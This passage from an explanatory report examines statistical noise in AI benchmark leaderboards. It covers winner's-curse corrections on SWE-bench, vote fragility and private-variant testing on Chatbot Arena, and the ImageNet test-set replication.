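The percentages are also a rough forecast for a new release with 500 tasks of the same kind. The gap between two entries would differ from today's gap because both tests involve luck, and their combined noise is √2, or 1.41, times that of one test. A draw of 268 tasks has nearly as much noise, 1.37 times that of the full test.

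Finally, Xu and colleagues group the entries into tiers. They go down the board from the leader, adding entries to a tier as long as all the rank intervals in it share at least one rank. When the next entry would break this rule, they start a new tier. The first tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries, all of which could plausibly be sixth, and the whole board has 15 tiers.

The 13 entries in the first tier are hard to put in order, but they are not all plausible winners. The top three together took first place in 86% of the redraws, and the fifth entry's interval does not reach second place. Identifying the plausible winners requires a separate test.

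The size of the first tier also depends on the settings. It has 15 entries with 90% intervals, 24 with 95%, and 29 with 99%. Xu and colleagues also tried moving all the tasks from the same software project up or down together, in case an agent that is good at one Django problem tends to be good at the others. The correction for first place hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the first tier shrank to four entries and the third entry became the most likely leader, at 33.8%. This test is rough because the benchmark covers only 12 projects. The correction seems much more reliable than the tiers.

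### Rank intervals with a guarantee

These intervals describe the ranks seen in the redraws, and Xu and colleagues do not guarantee that they contain the true rank 80% of the time. Bootstrap intervals for ranks can fail badly when models are tied. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated leaderboards with known true ranks and found that ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were.

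Neuhof and Benjamini's own method compares every pair of models with a paired test, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. It then counts how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. If four are significantly better than a given model and three are significantly worse, the method places it between fifth and fourth from last. In the simulations with ties, these intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time, though Neuhof and Benjamini acknowledge that they are wider than necessary.

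The method is designed for leaderboards that combine many separate datasets, and it predicts a model's rank on a new dataset. It first computes a rank interval for the model on each existing dataset. It then sorts the lower ends and the upper ends of these intervals into two lists, and takes a low value from the first and a high value from the second as the ends of the predicted range. The prediction holds if the new dataset is a random draw from the same source as the old ones.

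On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they compared 15 models this way. The models formed distinct groups in high-school macroeconomics, but in abstract algebra the intervals overlapped almost completely, so the order meant nothing. A single average over all subjects hides this difference. Their MMLU predictions are narrow partly because they chose a guarantee of only 45%. Their method covers some of the change in rank from moving to a new subject, as well as the change from new tasks of the same kind, which Xu and colleagues study.

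### Fourteen benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied their procedure to 14 benchmarks from five families. Besides SWE-bench and AlpacaEval 2, they included Tau2-Bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests; WildBench, in which an AI judge grades answers to real users' prompts; and LiveBench, which covers several skills.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction | Entries in first tier |
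|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Bash Only | 500 | 41 | 76.80 | 1.09 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.47 | 0.63 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30 | 0.87 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 0.18 | 1 |
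| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 0.54 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 0.09 | 2 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.56 | 0.12 | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.72 | 1.11 | 2 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.81 | 1.90 | 4 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 3.86 | 19 |

The correction was above one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and several entries shared the first tier on 12 of the 14. The largest corrections, 3.07 and 3.86 points, were on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

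Multiplying a correction by the square root of the number of tasks removes the effect of the test's length. The result is between 22 and 27 for Tau2 Airline and Retail, LiveBench Language and Instruction Following, and SWE-bench Multilingual and Bash Only, and 25 for first place on SWE-bench Verified. These boards differ in the table mostly because they have different numbers of tasks. On Tau2 Telecom, WildBench and pooled LiveBench, the result is only 2 or 3. The leaders of Tau2 Telecom and pooled LiveBench are far enough ahead that they came first in 94% and 99% of the redraws.

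A benchmark's makers can use the same arithmetic to work out how many tasks to write. Xu and colleagues estimate that keeping the expected overstatement on SWE-bench Verified below one point takes 631 tasks. Keeping it below half a point takes about 2,500 tasks, and below a tenth of a point about 63,000, if the models and the kind of task stay the same.

### Checking the correction

To test the correction on real data, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves. They ranked the models on the first half, corrected the scores, and checked how the same models did on the second half, which had played no part in choosing the winner. They did this 200 times for each benchmark.

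Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. For second to fifth place, the correction removed about half of the error.

The correction was less accurate on some benchmarks than on average. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench Instruction Following, it reduced the error from 7.83 points to 3.22, so the winner's score was still too high. On Tau2 Airline, it overcorrected, turning an overstatement of 4.35 points into an understatement of 1.59.

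A second check used 100 artificial leaderboards on which every true score was known. They were generated from a model fitted to the SWE-bench Verified results, with an ability for each entry and a difficulty for each task. The winner's score was on average 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 after it.

The split test and the simulation both suggest that the published correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified, 1.12 points, is slightly low. The split test found an overstatement of 1.96 points on half the benchmark. Half a benchmark has about √2 times the overstatement of the whole, so this corresponds to about 1.4 points on the full board. The simulation also gives 1.4 points.

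The simulation also shows how other methods compare.

| Method | Winner's average overstatement that remains | Typical error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage towards the average | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Sample splitting, rescaled to the full test | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Drawing fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |

Shrinkage does poorly because the 173 entries range from very weak to very strong, so the scores as a whole are highly reliable and the formula hardly changes them. Shrinking the leaders' scores towards the average of the top twenty would change them more.

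The root mean squared error, in the last column, falls much less than the average overstatement. The correction removes the part of the error that always goes in the same direction, but the winner's true score on any one leaderboard is still typically about a point and a half from the corrected score.

### What the correction leaves out

The theory behind the method assumes that models fall into groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group and clear gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues say this is an idealization, and that the method can correct too little or too much when real gaps are about as large as the noise.

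If two models have true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on a 500-task benchmark, the weaker one wins 43% of the time, and the winner's score is about 1.2 points too high on average. The correction reduces this error to 0.2 points. If the true scores are 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always wins and its score needs almost no correction, but the method still subtracts 0.18 points on average.

Xu and colleagues also warn that they used the published results as they were, so variation from rerunning the agents or judges needs its own assessment. This limit matters less for a leaderboard with one attempt per task, because each published result already includes the luck of that attempt. Redrawing tasks therefore captures this luck along with the luck of task selection, but it misses luck that affects a whole run at once, such as a fast machine.

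They don't account for selective entry. Suppose a team runs its agent five times and submits the best result. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the best of five will on average be 1.7 points above the agent's usual score on these tasks. This is nearly twice the correction for the tied leaders, and the leaderboard shows only the submitted run.

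Honest reporting is a disadvantage in a contest for the highest score. Arbuzov calculates that if one of ten bidders knows an item's exact worth, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A team that averages many runs has a similar but smaller disadvantage against rivals that submit one run each, since averaging removes only the noise between runs.

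The correction also doesn't remove the effects of leaked tasks and faulty tests from the score. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The 0.87-point correction for that benchmark's leader assumes that every task is sound.

### How large a lead a record needs

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks, and seven of the 13 were smaller than 0.90 points, the correction for the tied leaders of February 2026. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new record should beat the old one by more than the winner's curse. (The comparison is approximate, because the board had fewer entries when most of those records fell.)

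Luck alone can raise the top score. If equally good agents enter one after another, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the third 1 in 3, and so on. After a hundred entries, the top score will have risen about four times. It rose thirteen times in one year, far more than luck would produce, so the agents were certainly improving. But this does not show that any particular new leader was better than the one it replaced.

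A 0.9-point lead is also too low a threshold for significance. As the earlier section on this benchmark showed, the gap between neighbours in the top thirty typically has to reach about 15 tasks, or 3 points, to be significant, because its standard error is about 8 tasks.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets a stricter standard by asking whether a benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. The number of tasks this takes is

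N* = (2.8 × s / δ)²

where δ is the gap and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' results on one task. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, which also appeared in the calculation of how many runs a tester needs. The resolution ratio is q = N/N*, the number of tasks in the benchmark divided by the number it needs, and Kotawala counts a gap as resolved if q is at least 1. For neighbours at the top of SWE-bench Verified, this takes a gap of about 22 tasks, or 4.4 points. The median record of 2025, at 0.8 points, would need a benchmark of about 15,000 tasks.

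Kotawala notes that q contains the same information as a p-value, and that a low q does not mean two models are equal. The advantage of q is that readers can use it to see how much larger the test should have been. For example, Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B were 0.46 points apart on a test of 10,042 questions. The usual significance test gives p = 0.049, just under the conventional threshold, but q is only about 0.5.

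Of 40 comparisons between five small open models, 11 were unresolved. Every gap of 2 points or less was unresolved, and every gap above 5 points was resolved. On the much larger MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, four of the nine adjacent pairs in the top ten were unresolved. This rose to six when Kotawala allowed for correlation between results on questions in the same subject. One of the two additional pairs was 6.6 points apart, but it became unresolved because most of that gap came from a few subjects.

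Even q is too favorable to a new leader, because it uses the observed gap between first and second place, which is inflated for the same reason as the top score.

The top models are also hard to tell apart on some newer coding benchmarks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) introduces a test of coding agents on chains of linked changes to a project and compares it with two similar benchmarks, SWE-Milestone and SlopCodeBench. On those two, no pair among the top five models differs significantly. On the new benchmark, the leader beats each of the nine other models (p ≤ 0.036), and 26 of the 45 pairs of models differ significantly.

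All these tests ask whether an average lead is real, and a real average lead may still come from a few unusual datasets. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers take "state of the art" to mean something broader, and checks this on ten public leaderboards that each combine several datasets or subjects. For each pair of top models, Oh asks whether the one with the better average passes three tests:

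- The average gap is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gap across datasets.
- The model wins on more than 60% of the datasets.
- It would take the removal of more than 20% of the datasets to reverse the order.

On six of the ten leaderboards, more than half of the pairs failed at least one test. The share ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a time-series forecasting benchmark. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, which are the ones people make most claims about.

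Oh also reports that the failure rate on MMLU stayed about the same whether the analysis used 7 subjects or all 57, and concludes that more tasks will not fix the problem. This is compatible with the rule that four times as many tasks halve the winner's curse, because that rule concerns the precision of the average. The three tests measure how much the gap varies from one dataset to another, and none of them has a term that shrinks as datasets are added. A model that wins on 55% of subjects will still win on about 55% of them if there are ten times as many.

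Oh proposes that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" or "achieves lowest average error" when that is all they have shown, and report how often the model wins and by how much. For SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, that would mean writing that two entries tied for the highest score and a third solved two fewer tasks.

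## Chatbot Arena: few votes, many entries

Outside researchers have counted the attempts that entrants make on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by popular vote. Nobody outside the teams knows how often entrants to SWE-bench Verified make several attempts and submit only the best one.

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because visitors write their own prompts, there is no fixed set of tasks. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 9.2 million votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). Many pairs of models have never been compared directly, because Arena retired the older one before the newer one existed.

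### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has a rating R, and the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

How often voters prefer one model to another depends only on the gap between their ratings. Voters prefer a model with a 100-point lead 64% of the time, and one with a 7-point lead, the gap between first and second place on 22 November, 51% of the time.

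A computer then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Two models that were never paired can still get comparable ratings through the opponents they share. The method assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every match-up, which can't be quite true if one model is better at code and another at poetry.

The formula also gives the sampling error in a rating. Near a 50% win rate, one rating point corresponds to 0.144 percentage points of win rate. With n votes between evenly matched models, the win rate has a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points, so the rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points. This gives a 95% interval of ±10.4 points for a model with 4,273 votes and ±4.7 for one with 20,779. In November 2026, Arena published intervals of ±10 and ±5 for two models with these vote counts.

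### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), at MIT and IBM, worked out how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top model. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* uses a shortcut:

1. Fit the ratings to all the votes and pick two models to test, starting with the closest pair.
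2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change without each vote. A formula gives this approximately, with no need to refit the ratings.
3. Delete the few votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the ratings again without those votes and check whether the order has reversed.

The last step rules out false alarms, but the method can still miss a fragile ranking, because votes that each matter little may matter a lot together.

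Upsets influence ratings the most. If a model with 2,000 votes loses a match that it had a 90% chance of winning, deleting that loss raises its rating by about 0.3 points. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two upsets swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Both upsets were losses by the original runner-up, one to the much weaker Vicuna-13b on a question about packaging Python code and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B on a request for C++ projects to put on a CV. The researchers had GPT-5.1 judge both matches again, and it rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better each time.

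They also ran the test on other leaderboards and on sports results, and repeated it with 1% of the votes or matches deleted at random.

| Data | Judge | Deletions that change the leader | Share | Leader unchanged after random 1% deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 77 of 100 trials |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% | 100 |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 100 |
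| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 100 |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100 |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% | 100 |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% | 100 |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% | 100 |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% | 100 |

These small percentages don't prove that the rankings are noise, because fragility of this kind is different from sampling error. If two equally good models meet n times, the difference between their win counts has a standard deviation of √n, so a lead becomes statistically significant at about 1.96√n wins. With 10,000 matches that is 196 wins, and deleting 197 of the leader's wins, or about 2% of the votes, reverses the order. With a million matches the threshold is 1,960 wins, so an equally significant lead can be reversed by deleting about 0.2% of the votes.

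The random deletions are a better guide to sampling error. Deleting 1% of the votes at random shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. On Chatbot Arena this changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, so the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. A new set of votes of the same size would have reversed the order nearly half the time, and an ordinary confidence interval would have shown that the two models were tied. On the other leaderboards, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials, which shows only that its lead was larger than about a quarter of a standard error. A lead of that size would still be far from significant.

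The worst-case test is also useful because a bootstrap treats the votes as independent random draws, but one careless or dishonest person can cast many of them. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Min and colleagues (2025) in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has filtered out votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns since September 2025.

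MT-bench held up best. Huang and colleagues credit its carefully written questions and, for the human votes, its expert judges. It also has only six models, so fewer are close together. Closeness matters, because when the researchers removed every match involving the models in second to fifth place on Chatbot Arena, it took 63 deletions to change the leader instead of two. That is only 0.11% of the votes, against 2.74% on MT-bench. MT-bench's smaller size accounts for a factor of about four in the difference, and wider gaps or better judging must account for the rest.

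### The best of 27 private variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena votes in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous names and publishes a score only if the model becomes public. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none.

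The Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard also differed from the version people could download. Arena said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized to appeal to voters (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants is expected to rate about two standard errors above its true rating (m₂₇ = 2.0). With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the overstatement is about 13 points, which would lift the ninth-placed model on the November 2026 leaderboard to fourth. With 1,000 votes per variant, the overstatement would be about 22 points.

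A maker gains more when its variants differ in ability, but part of that gain is real. On average, the best observed rating is m₂₇ × √(var(T) + var(E)) above the variants' mean, and the real share of that gain equals the reliability, R. The table assumes 3,000 votes per variant.

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Reliability | Best of 27, above the average variant | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
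| 0 points | 0 | 13 points | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The real gain is a gain in winning Arena votes, which may come from a more pleasing style.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on Chatbot Arena by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Based on the published confidence intervals, the gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 standard errors, which is common by chance. The gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably includes some real difference.

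### Arena's reply

Arena answered that its intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the result was no surprise. The intervals did overlap, but noise of that size is what makes it worthwhile to enter many variants. Arena also rejected the paper's simulated gains, which reached 100 points, because the simulation used an arbitrary variance that did not come from Arena's data. Arena's own estimate of the effect was "around +11 Elo after 50 tests and 3000 votes", where Elo means rating points. The formula for 50 equally good variants gives a similar gain of 14 points. Arena also defended the practice of entering many variants, writing, "A good benchmark should help people find the best model."

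Arena mainly argued that "selection bias quickly goes to zero" as new votes arrive. The speed depends on whether Arena still counts the old votes. If a variant enters the public leaderboard with 3,000 private votes and a score 13 points too high through luck, and Arena pools those votes with 2,000 new ones, the score is still about 8 points too high. With 27,000 new votes, the excess falls to about 1.3 points.

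The two sides also disagreed about access. Arena said that any company could test as many variants as its system could handle, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It put the share of open models on the site at 40.9%, and said the paper had put it at 8.8%. Most of this difference comes from the definition of "open". Singh and colleagues attributed 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose makers release only the weights, for a total of 38.6%.

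The remaining inequality is large. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. On some days, a single model from one of these companies appeared in 34% of all matches, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. More votes narrow the interval around a model's rating but do not by themselves raise the rating, and Arena reweights the votes so that uneven sampling does not bias the ratings.

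The prompts collected with the votes may help companies more than the votes do, because companies can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this is weak evidence about human votes, because an AI judge marks Arena-Hard. If the gain carries over to human votes, it comes from tuning to the test, and collecting more votes will not remove it.

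Since September 2025, Arena has labeled the scores of models it tested anonymously "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after the public release. It did not adopt the paper's proposals to publish every private score and to limit each company to a few variants at a time. Arena's policy since April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows companies to test multiple variants, see their results privately and withdraw them.

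### Scoring the winner on fresh data

The general remedy is to choose the winner on one set of data and score it on another, as Xu and colleagues did to check their correction. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for prompt tuning, which means trying many sets of instructions for the same model and keeping the one that works best. Prompt tuning poses the same problem as testing many variants.

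The SIREN method starts once the prompt search has finished and the shortlist is fixed. It randomly splits a new set of questions in two and uses the first half to weight the prompts, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It then takes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results. A bootstrap over the questions gives the confidence interval, which accounts for uncertainty about which prompts deserve the most weight.

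Zhang and colleagues tried this with 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. When they chose the best prompt and reported its score on the same questions, the results were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. SIREN's results stayed within 0.2 points of it.

Not all of that difference is luck. The reference uses SIREN's own weighting, which gives a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another only about 1.1 times its weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and a prompt that is really better will score above it. A fairer comparison is with another method in the paper. It picks a single winner on one half of the questions and scores it on the other half, again over ten splits. The naive scores exceed those by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which still slightly overstates the luck, because a winner picked on only half the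 questions is somewhat worse.

For Arena, the equivalent would be to let a company choose its variant by the private votes and then calculate the public rating only from votes cast after release. That would remove the luck and keep any real advantage. New prompts arrive every day, so the only drawback would be a wider interval in the first weeks. Arena did something similar for another model in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month.

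### A lead of a few points

These were the top six places on Arena's text leaderboard around mid-November 2026:

| Place | Model | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
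| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |

Arena calls its rank interval the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is the number of models, including itself, whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Carbon's interval starts at 1,516, and the only other models whose intervals reach above that are Argon and Muse Wonder, so its worst possible rank is third.

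The margin of error on the gap between two models is √(a² + b²), where a and b are the models' own margins. For Carbon and Argon this is 11 points, which is larger than the 4-point gap between them. The odds that Carbon is really better are about 3 to 1, before allowing for the luck that helps a model reach first place. Even if the true gap is 4 points, voters would prefer Carbon only 50.6% of the time.

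The gap between two models with margins of ±5 must be about 7 points to be significant, and two new models with margins of ±10 need a gap of about 14. Among the 14 pairs of neighbours in the top 15, only Argon and Muse Wonder, which are 11 points apart, differ significantly. Scores in small categories are much noisier. The leader of one Arena category scored 1,564 ± 25 from 605 votes, and its 19-point lead needed to be 28 points to be significant.

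Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser standard than testing whether the gap between their scores is significant. Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 count as tied because both could be third, even though they are 19 points apart and a 12-point gap would be significant.

The intervals cover only the luck in the votes, and Arena keeps changing what people vote on. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had turned into comparisons. These sessions have longer, harder prompts and more coding. Voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation, so Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model. Such changes cause version effects without any new release.

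The model setting behind an entry can also change. According to Arena, Gemini 4 Neon ranked third on 18 November with a rating of 1,518, and third again four days later with 1,512. The first rating was for its "High" setting and the second for "xHigh", so the 6-point drop does not show that the same model got worse.

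## ImageNet: a second test set built the same way

When Arena's order changes, the cause may be new votes, new kinds of prompt or new model settings. ImageNet, an older image-recognition benchmark, allowed a cleaner test because researchers could build a second test set by the original method and run the same models on both.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known benchmark, an image-recognition model has to assign each picture to one of 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" or "throne". Through the 2010s, developers trained their models on about a million of the pictures and compared them on the same 50,000 others, often tuning the models to improve that score. After almost a decade, the high scores might have depended heavily on those particular 50,000 pictures.

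### Rebuilding the test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* with 10,000 new images, ten per class. They took candidate images from the photo site Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had, and used only those from about the same years. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to select the pictures that showed the named object from grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each picture. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, which tends to be low for blurry or confusing pictures.

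The workers also judged some of the original images, so the researchers could choose new ones with the same mix of selection frequencies in each class. Finally, the researchers reviewed their selection by hand. In one draft, about half of the great white sharks were museum models or statues, and the researchers replaced some.

All 67 existing models tested on both sets did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points, equivalent to about five years of progress on the benchmark. Their order hardly changed.

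| Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet, large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| SENet-154 | 81.3% | 70.5% | 5 | 5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| PNASNet, mobile | 74.1% | 60.9% | 44 | 48 |
| BN-Inception | 73.5% | 62.1% | 48 | 43 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Of the 67 models, 32 kept their place and 59 moved by two places or fewer. BN-Inception moved the most, by five places. Spearman's rho between the two orders is 0.997. Only 39 of the 2,211 pairs of models swapped order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.96, and the models in each of those pairs were at most about 0.8 points apart on the old images.

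The top four places were much less stable. They belonged to two designs, NASNet and PNASNet, in two software versions each. The four scores were within 0.4 points of each other on the old images and within about 0.1 points on the new ones, and five of the six pairs of models changed order.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Bad luck in the draw of images was too small, since a score on 10,000 images has a 95% interval of about ±1 point. Tuning to the old test should have hurt the later models most, because their makers had had the most chances to tune. In fact the better models, which were mostly the later ones, lost slightly less. A model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each extra point on the old images was worth 1.11 points on the new ones. (Tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the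 same amount, which this comparison would not reveal.)

The new images might still have been harder. The researchers built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates to see how much the choice of pictures mattered. With only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, the average drop shrank to 3.2 points. With the ten most-selected pictures in each class, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. The choice among correctly labelled pictures could therefore change the average score by 14 points.

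### Why the new images were harder than intended

The researchers matched the selection frequencies of the new and old images so that both sets would be equally easy to recognise. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching made the new test harder, through regression to the mean.

A selection frequency from ten workers is a noisy score. Suppose that a Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture both get 0.75. Flickr search results include many poor pictures, so the Flickr picture's score was probably lucky and its true frequency is probably below 0.75. ImageNet's creators had already removed most poor pictures, so the ImageNet picture's true frequency is probably above 0.75. This is the shrinkage described in the first section, with each score shrinking toward the average for its own source.

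Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is tossed ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will come up heads every time. The records of those fair coins match those of the rigged coins, but about half of their next tosses will be tails. Only new tosses can reveal the difference. Recht and colleagues did not see the problem because they relied on their original measurements, which gave the new images an average selection frequency of 73%, slightly above the 71% for the old ones.

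In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues work out what this kind of matching produces. If the true frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, and ImageNet's follow a similar curve shifted upwards, the new set is a blend. With n workers per picture, a share of

n / (n + α + β)

of it looks like ImageNet, and the rest looks like unfiltered Flickr. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the ImageNet-like share is 71%. With 40 workers it would be 91%. The formula also gives the reliability of the workers' readings across the Flickr pool, so the matching is only as good as the readings are reliable.

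Engstrom and colleagues tested this on the real images by collecting new judgments from 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures are higher than before, probably because they screened their workers and paid them more, but the new images now had a clearly lower average. The original data fit the same explanation. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original workers' judgments per picture, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

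They then estimated how the models would have scored if the new images had matched ImageNet's true mix of selection frequencies. Reweighting the images by the 40-worker readings reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those readings are noisy too, so some of the bias remained, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced the drop further, to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The bias therefore explains about 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or roughly 70%.

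The remaining 3.6 points may come from changes in how workers judged pictures, from other differences between the images, or from tuning to the old test. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these causes. Their correction also lowered the slope between old and new accuracy to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the better models may not have lost less accuracy than the others. They did not lose more either, so there is still no sign that tuning inflated the later models' scores in particular.

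### Why the order held

The mistake in the matching was a large version effect on the scores and had almost no effect on the ranks. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between skill and difficulty, a model's accuracy is

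F((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where F is the cumulative normal curve. Harder images raise μ and lower every model's accuracy, but a model with a higher s still scores higher. For example, a change in μ that takes one model from 80% to 70% would take another from 75% to about 64%. The gap between them widens from 5 points to 6 even though neither model has changed. The researchers present this only as an illustration. It leaves out the possibility that some pictures suit one model better than another.

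The order also held because the noise was small compared with the differences between models. At these accuracies, a score has a standard error of about 0.2 points on the 50,000 old images and 0.5 on the 10,000 new ones, while the models ranged from 21% to 83%. Without the six weakest models, the standard deviation of the other 61 was still 3.6 points. If the models share half of their noise, as on the invented leaderboard, then by the formula for reversed pairs, sampling luck alone would swap about 3% of the 1,830 pairs among these 61 models, or around 50. All 39 actual swaps were between models in this group, so luck could explain all of them.

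With 500 images in each test instead, the same 61 models would have swapped about 16% of their pairs.

Language models near the top of a leaderboard have neither advantage. Suppose two of them have true scores of around 75%, one point apart, on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The measured gap has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the weaker model would come out ahead about 30% of the time, and the order would differ between two equivalent releases 42% of the time. On 10,000 tasks, the weaker model would come out ahead about 1% of the time.

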